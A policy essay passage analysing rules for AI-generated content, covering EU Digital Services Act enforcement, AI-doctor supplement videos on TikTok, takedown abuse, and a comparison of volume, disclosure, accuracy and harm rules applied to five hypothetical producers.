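The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for harm before a victim complains. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, how their services could contribute to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and damage to minors, elections or public health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

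These duties can apply even if no single item is unlawful. On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok for recommending one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image to the same person. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. The Commission treated repeated exposure as the source of harm, and a repetition rule that compares files only approximates that exposure.

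No final decision or fine under the Act appears to concern synthetic content so far. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, and the US government is joining X's challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted corrective measures from X in July 2026.

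The closest case to a decision on synthetic content concerns Meta. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, covers millions of scam advertisements with billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission alleges that Meta failed to properly assess tactics such as using AI-generated or manipulated content to make public figures seem to have profited from an investment. The video of the Indian finance minister worked in much the same way. The Commission wants Meta to take measures such as verifying its advertisers and sharing warning signs with banks, which would also stop scammers who don't use AI.

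The finding comes more than two and a half years after the Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, and Meta can still contest it. The risk had remained largely unchanged through four of Meta's annual reports.

A company that assesses its own risks can also leave out the awkward ones. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports listed Grok as a risk, although it was part of the service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's investigation of X over Grok was still unresolved in early December, so Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another ban before enforcing the law it had. However, the ban covers small nudification apps, which the duty to assess systemic risks does not.

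### The doctors who sold supplements

Hundreds of short videos caused the harm in the case of Rosabella, a supplement brand. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how independent creators used AI to generate doctors and speakers to promote the brand's products, and earned a commission when viewers bought through a link. One creator, Harry Chang, copied a script from another account, changed it to describe a secret liver remedy, and got 1.3 million views. One job advertised for the brand was for an editor who could produce ten AI videos a day.

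Rosabella's founder said in a recruitment video that the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month. He may have exaggerated, since he was trying to attract more of them. If the figure is right and the commission was 20 percent, sales came to $2 million, or about 67,000 bottles at $30 each. Few people would sue over $30, even if they could tell that the powder had done nothing for them.

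TikTok could have discovered much of the problem early. According to Science Feedback (2026), Rolling Stone was reporting in March 2025 on AI-generated doctors who sold unproven supplements. One video in the later lawsuit, showing a doctor in a white coat, dates from 14 June 2025. TikTok could have asked the account holder that day who the doctor was, and the FTC could have asked for the evidence behind the health claims, without either waiting for a customer to be injured.

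Humann, a competitor that sells beetroot supplements, seems to have been the first to sue. It filed against Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, in February 2026. A competitor has an advantage over a customer because it can add up the effect of hundreds of videos on its own sales. But Humann has to connect those videos to Ambrosia. It alleges that Ambrosia coached creators in a private chat channel, and Ambrosia replies that Humann has not plausibly shown that it induced anything. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

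In a similar case, Shein, an online clothing retailer, claims that its rival Temu is responsible for influencers' false statements. MLex reports that the case is proceeding to discovery, when each side must hand over documents. If Humann also reaches discovery, the chat messages could show who told the creators what to make.

The best evidence of physical injury has little to do with AI. McEvoy's *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall over extensively drug-resistant salmonella, and that officials linked a moringa supplement to several illnesses. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* mentions an older woman with an autoimmune condition who bought Rosabella's moringa. A customer who fell ill could sue over the contamination.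 But the AI videos did not cause the contamination, and a human presenter who sold as many bottles would have exposed as many people.

Inventing a doctor's face costs a producer no more than copying a real doctor's, and it also means that no real doctor has a reason to complain. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes deepfakes of real academics, including videos in which a Professor Taylor-Robinson appeared to give advice about the menopause, on which he is not an expert. He could report the videos as impersonation, and even then TikTok did not remove them at first.

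### Harm too thin to prove

Even an honest investigation may fail to identify the victims. Suppose ten million people watch an AI-generated doctor who advises them to stop taking their blood-pressure pills. About 1,000 of them would have stopped that month anyway, and the video persuades another 100 to stop. For any one of these 1,100 people, the chance that the video was responsible is 100 in 1,100, or about 9 percent. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 1,100 could lose their cases unless they had better evidence, such as a message to a friend about the video.

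The audience in this example is large but plausible. Hallam, a British marketing agency, examined 1,198 health videos on TikTok and found AI-generated content in 40 percent of the most viewed, according to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*. The top AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views. Hallam did not count how many of the videos gave bad advice, and some may have been sensible.

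Causation is even harder to prove when there are several producers. If the 100 people had each watched 20 such videos from 20 accounts, no single account would be the likely cause of any person's harm. A class action can combine many small losses, but the claimants must still show what caused them. Risk duties work better here because a regulator can act on the estimate of 100 without naming any of those people, though it would still have to persuade a court that the estimate was sound.

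Courts may never recognise some damage as an injury. An editor who spends his mornings on machine-written stories loses time, but no single story takes enough of it to justify a lawsuit.

### False notices and lawful pictures

Removal on request is fast because the platform does not wait for proof, which also makes it open to abuse. American copyright law has used a similar system since 1998. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine. About 4 percent targeted material that did not match the work in question, which would be more than four million requests across the full set. Another 28 percent or so raised other doubts, for example because the use might have been lawful, though a doubtful request isn't necessarily wrong.

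Some false requests are deliberate. In 2019, YouTube sued a man for filing false copyright notices against video-game channels and demanding money to withdraw them. He settled for $25,000 and apologised. Competitors also have a motive to file them. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Survival of Influencer’s Suit Threatens More IP Takedown Fights* (2024) expected influencers to file more removal requests against each other after a judge let one sue another for copying her style.

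Under copyright law, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant sues. People who knowingly make false claims can owe damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no counter-notice and no specific penalty for a false request, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove a lawful picture in good faith.

The incentives therefore favour removal. Suppose a moderator thinks a removal request has only a 1 percent chance of being valid. If the FTC penalised every missed removal, leaving the picture up would cost the platform $531 on average, far more than one picture is likely to earn, while removing it would cost almost nothing.

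The number of lawful pictures this affects is unknown. A moderator can easily reject a request to remove a video of a politician's speech, because it contains no nudity, but will find it much harder to judge consent. An adult performer's video looks the same whether or not she agreed to its publication, and a stalker could pretend to be her and have it removed. Asking for proof of identity would stop some of this abuse, but it would also make frightened victims give more personal information to the site that hosts the picture.

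A copyright-style counter-notice would be risky here if it restored the picture during the dispute. It would be safer to keep the picture hidden and let the uploader request a quick review. A performer loses some income if a lawful video is hidden for a week, but a victim may suffer much more if the picture returns for that long. Penalizing knowingly false requests, but not honest mistakes, would help with both problems.

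### What harm rules leave alone

The main argument for harm rules is that they interfere little with people who haven't hurt anyone. A publisher can reissue 1,000 old books, and a songwriter who can't sing can generate an album, without staying under a quota or proving how much of the work a person did. Most other rules on AI content burden such people to some extent in order to catch fraudsters.

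Harm rules are also more likely to survive in American courts than general bans on falsehood, as *Alvarez* and *Kohls v. Bonta* suggest. Most harm rules apply equally to human-made content, although the EU's nudification ban covers only AI systems. If Rosabella's creators had hired actors in white coats to read the same scripts, Humann could have brought much the same lawsuit.

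## Five producers tested against every rule

Lawmakers and platforms tend to write a rule with one kind of producer in mind, but the rule applies to everyone who meets its conditions. Testing each rule on the same five invented producers makes the rules easier to compare.

An operator runs 200 channels, each posting one AI-generated story a day from shared templates. A newsroom's software turns public records into 3,000 accurate local reports a month, or 100 a day, and publishes them automatically. A teacher records one lecture a week, and an AI system dubs it into 20 languages in a copy of her voice, so she has 21 videos to upload. A fraudster posts a single video in which the cloned voice of a bank's chief executive recommends a fake investment. A supplement seller posts three videos a day with an AI-generated "doctor", whose statements are mostly true but misleading. For example, the doctor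 mentions that people with low vitamin D have more heart disease, but not that large trials found that supplements did not prevent it.

Suppose all five work professionally and publish in the EU on a platform that pays for popular content. The platform's volume rule allows five uploads a day per account. Its repetition rule stops payment to accounts whose items are too similar, and its origin rule stops payment for fully AI-generated items. The disclosure rule is Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Under the accuracy rule, the platform removes false statements of fact, and under the harm rule, a producer must compensate anyone who can prove an injury. In the table, "yes" means that the rule catches the producer. The rest of each cell gives the easiest response, or what a legitimate producer must do or lose.

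| Rule | Story operator | Newsroom | Teacher | Fraudster | AI "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No: each channel posts once a day | Yes: gets an exemption, opens 20 accounts or drops 95 reports a day | Yes: spreads each lecture over five days | No | No |
| Repetition | Yes: has a language model vary the plots | Probably: adds its own reporting or loses payment | Possibly: puts every language on one video | No | Possibly: changes the ailment and the script |
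| Origin | Yes: adds a few seconds of his own voice | Yes: has a person write part of each report or loses payment | No: keeps the original footage as proof | No: the platform does not pay him anyway | Yes: lives on supplement sales |
| Disclosure | Only if the pictures look real: switches to cartoons or adds a label | Yes: labels its reports or has people check them | Yes: labels the dubbed versions or uses subtitles | Yes: ignores the rule | Yes: adds a label or hires an actor |
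| Accuracy | No: presents the stories as fiction | Rarely: corrects its mistakes | Rarely: pays for translation checks or drops languages | Yes: posts again from a new account | Rarely: cuts the few false statements |
| Harm | No | Only if a mistake injures someone: pays compensation | Only if a mistranslation injures someone: pays compensation | Yes: hides his identity | Rarely: keeps each buyer's loss small |

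### The less obvious results

The volume rule catches the newsroom and the teacher but misses the other three. The newsroom could open 20 accounts, perhaps one for each town it covers, but it would be splitting its output just as a spammer does. To catch the operator, the platform would have to add up the uploads from all accounts with the same owner, which would come to 200 a day. A limit of 150 would then separate him from the newsroom, but only because of the numbers chosen here, since an operator with 100 channels would publish the same amount as the newsroom.

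The teacher's result depends on how the platform counts uploads. YouTube lets creators attach several soundtracks to one video, which would turn her 21 uploads into one. Without that feature, she might also have trouble with the repetition rule, because software that compares meaning can match reworded scripts and could match translations too.

The newsroom could also lose income if it turned its reports into videos. YouTube does not pay channels that only read out text they did not create, and gives news feeds as an example, so the newsroom would have to show that its own software wrote the reports. Even then, YouTube expects AI content made from generic templates to add "original, authentic insights", which a report on planning applications is unlikely to contain.

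Article 50 burdens the accurate newsroom more than the story operator. The newsroom must label nearly all its reports unless somebody checks them. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time jobs. The duty to label text does not cover the operator's fiction, and he can avoid labels on the pictures by using drawings. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) also do not count a copied voice for a fictional character as a deepfake, as long as nobody is misled about who is narrating. These results make sense for a rule that helps people judge information, but Article 50 will do little about repetitive fiction.

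The teacher could violate the accuracy rule through mistakes she can't notice. If a lecture has 400 sentences and the AI system seriously mistranslates one in 400, she publishes about 20 serious errors a week, mostly in languages she can't read. A rule that required intent would exempt her, but viewers of the Polish version might never get a correction.

The supplement seller breaks more rules than the operator but could keep selling under most of them. He has to label the doctor as AI-generated, but the label may not make the doctor much less persuasive. YouTube's rule against AI experts would stop his advertising income, which hardly matters because he makes money by selling supplements. The same rule would stop payment to a health charity whose avatar read out advice that real doctors had approved. The charity would have to put a person on camera or do without the money.

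The fraudster will ignore every rule if he doesn't expect to be found. The disclosure rule still has some value, because an authority can act on a missing label before anyone loses money. In the United States, authorities would have to rely mainly on older laws, such as those against fraud. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported earlier in 2026 that neither chamber of Congress had considered legislation on AI-generated images other than those involving sexual abuse, which none of the five producers makes.

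### Requiring both rules or either one

None of these rules catches the operator, the fraudster and the seller while sparing the newsroom and the teacher, so a platform might try combining two of them. Suppose rule A catches 80 percent of abusers and 2 percent of legitimate producers, and rule B catches 60 percent and 1 percent. If their errors are independent, a platform that acts only when both rules apply catches 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of abusers and 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02 percent of legitimate producers. A platform that acts when either rule applies catches 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 92 percent of abusers, but also 1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 2.98 percent of legitimate producers.

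On a platform with 1,000 abusers and 100,000 legitimate producers, penalising only producers flagged by both rules catches 480 abusers and 20 legitimate producers. Penalising producers flagged by either rule catches 920 abusers and 2,980 legitimate producers, so about three-quarters of those penalised have done nothing wrong.

Platforms already apply several rules at once. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sorts social media platforms' policies into four groups: general content rules, disclosure, extra limits on matters such as quality and ownership, and limits on payment. If four independent rules each wrongly penalise 1 percent of legitimate producers, together they wrongly penalise 3.9 percent.

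The 0.02 percent figure for requiring both rules is probably far too low, because errors are rarely independent. The newsroom publishes a lot and repeats itself because software writes its reports from templates, so a volume rule and a repetition rule will tend to catch it together. In the extreme case, rule A wrongly catches everyone rule B does, and requiring both catches 1 percent of legitimate producers, or 1,000 people instead of 20.

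Academic publishing provides some evidence that work failing one test is more likely to fail another. The editors of the journal Organization Science ran an AI detector on the abstracts of submitted papers. They had rejected 69.6 percent of papers whose abstracts scored 70 percent or more without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7 percent of those whose abstracts scored 15 percent or less, according to HaystackID, a legal-technology company. Much of this overlap may be justified, since AI-written papers may well be worse. But an honest researcher who writes stiff, formulaic English could also do badly with both the detector and the editors.

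Requiring both violations before the platform acts has another weakness, because an abuser can escape by complying with only the cheaper rule. Suppose the operator can stay under a volume limit for six cents a video by opening more accounts, and can get a properly different plot from a language model for ten cents. He pays six cents and keeps reusing his plot if the platform acts only when he breaks both rules, but has to pay 16 cents if breaking either is enough. The 48 percent would probably fall as abusers learned which rule was cheaper to follow.

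The way a platform combines rules matters as much as which rules it chooses. For example, a rule modelled on the CAN-SPAM Act that applied only to high volumes of false content would catch none of the five producers. The newsroom and the teacher are honest, the operator publishes fiction, the fraudster has only one video, and the seller posts too little false content.

### Penalties, duties and payment

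A rule-maker can use each trigger for a different purpose instead of requiring several at once. Volume can be an aggravating factor that increases the penalty for something that is already an offence. The newsroom could then publish as much as it liked, provided its reports were lawful. But this design does nothing about the operator, who has committed no other offence. It also gives the fraudster the lightest penalty, unless the penalty depends on his victims' losses too.

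A rule that counts false items can punish automation errors harshly. If a fault in the newsroom's template reverses the outcome of every planning decision it reports for a day, one mistake produces 100 false reports. A fairer rule would count the fault once, at least if the newsroom corrected the reports promptly.

Volume can also trigger extra duties, as it does for bulk email. Suppose anyone who publishes more than 1,000 items a month has to register the owner of all the accounts involved and check a random sample of 100 items. This would apply to the newsroom and to the operator, who publishes about 6,000 a month, but not to the other three. The newsroom would spend about 17 hours a month on checks instead of 500. If 1 percent of its reports were wrong, the sample would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 5 percent were wrong, the chance would be more than 99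 percent. Checking a sample is therefore a good way to find a faulty template, but it can easily miss rare mistakes.

The operator's fiction would pass a fact-check, but registration would link his 200 channels, so the platform could judge repetition across all of them. He might respond by paying other people to register some of the channels.

Digital Watch's *AI slop's meteoric rise and the impact of synthetic content in 2026* says it is hard to define when volume becomes a systemic problem rather than isolated misuse. If regulators choose the wrong volume, a threshold does less damage than a cap.

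Making loss of payment the first sanction works best against the operator. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) cites Kapwing's estimate that 278 YouTube channels with only AI-generated videos earned about $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. Kapwing found these channels among the most popular in each country, so a typical channel will earn far less. Even at $200 a month per channel, the operator would lose $40,000 a month and have little reason to continue. An interviewee in Fortune (2026) makes the same argument about AI slop in general.

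Wrongly stopping payment is also easier to undo than most other mistakes. The platform can hold the money during an appeal and pay it out if the producer wins, while readers still get the newsroom's reports. A small newsroom might run out of cash in the meantime, though. Stopping payment is the wrong first response to the fraudster, because the video has to come down. It also does not affect the seller's main income.

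A tax would take only part of the operator's profit. rightstech's *Taxing the Slop* discusses such a proposal, but any tax on AI content needs a test of whether a human or AI made it. The article describes a count of podcasts from one 24-hour period in which about 10 percent were not firmly classified as human or AI-made. A tax office would have to decide whether to tax the producers of those podcasts.

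### Proposals that combine triggers

The most detailed recent proposal is *AI Slop*, a September 2026 draft by Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University. It defines slop as content that someone produces with little effort using a probabilistic automated system, that burdens the recipients much more than the sender, and that tends to degrade a field such as research or music.

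The definition doesn't require low quality. HaystackID explains that a quality test would catch every clumsy first draft but miss a polished report that nobody takes responsibility for. The definition also excludes AI-generated earthquake alerts, which take little effort and are sometimes wrong, because they don't degrade the field and may improve it.

The newsroom would probably be safe for the same reason, especially in towns with no reporters. The teacher puts real effort into her lectures. The seller's videos seem to meet all three conditions. The operator is harder to classify, because it is unclear how his stories burden people who choose to watch them. The fraudster may have worked on his video for days, in which case it isn't slop, but fraud law applies to him anyway.

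Silbey and Hartzog treat each condition as a matter of degree, so content can be more or less sloppy. This is realistic, but HaystackID notes that organisations usually need a yes or no. Silbey and Hartzog also doubt that milder measures are enough. They call it half-hearted that Medium, a publishing site, keeps AI-generated work out of its paid section but lets people read it free. In their view, disclosure rules don't fully account for how much volume affects what readers can find.

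Other scholars question whether slop is as bad as the name suggests. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that it has a social function because people collectively want more content than humans can supply. That is a fair defence of the operator if people enjoy his stories. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia IGP, 2026) adds that critics dismissed tabloids and reality television before recognising that they mattered. This is a reason to be cautious about any rule that requires officials to judge whether content degrades culture.

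In June 2026, Sachita Nishal, Marijn Sax and Kimon Kieslich objected to definitions based on whether content satisfies individual preferences, because these leave out social and political questions. For example, viewers might enjoy all of the operator's stories while human storytellers lose the income they need to keep working. Their paper's title, *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, suggests they were answering Kommers and colleagues.

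The software developer Simon Willison offers a simpler test. In *40 posts tagged “slop”*, he describes slop as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". This test works well for an inbox but is harder to apply to a feed. Nobody reviews the newsroom's reports, but people who visit its website have asked for them. If a recommendation system shows strangers the same reports, those reports become unrequested, even though the newsroom has changed nothing.

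*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) bases its recommendations on whether content is AI-generated, what it is about and the producer's record. It recommends that platforms require creators to disclose AI-generated content on at least a list of sensitive subjects, including politicians, elections, protests, mental illness, sexual behaviour and medical treatments. Creators who fail to disclose would be permanently banned under a three-strikes rule. Platforms would also work together to detect copycat content so they could label coordinated campaigns during elections and crises.

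The law firm Clifford Chance criticised the EU's draft Code of Practice on the grounds that broad labelling duties may not separate harmless uses from deceptive ones. The British proposal's list of subjects partly addresses this problem. The teacher would need a label for a lecture on treating depression but not for one on algebra. However, the list does not mention investments, so it would not cover the fraudster's video unless a platform added that subject.

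*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) supports attaching a penalty, arguing that detection alone does not address creators' incentives to hide their use of AI. But the platform would have to define a strike carefully. If the teacher forgot to label the 20 dubbed versions of her lecture on depression and each one counted as a strike, she would pass the limit in a single upload. The seller could abandon an account after two strikes and open another.
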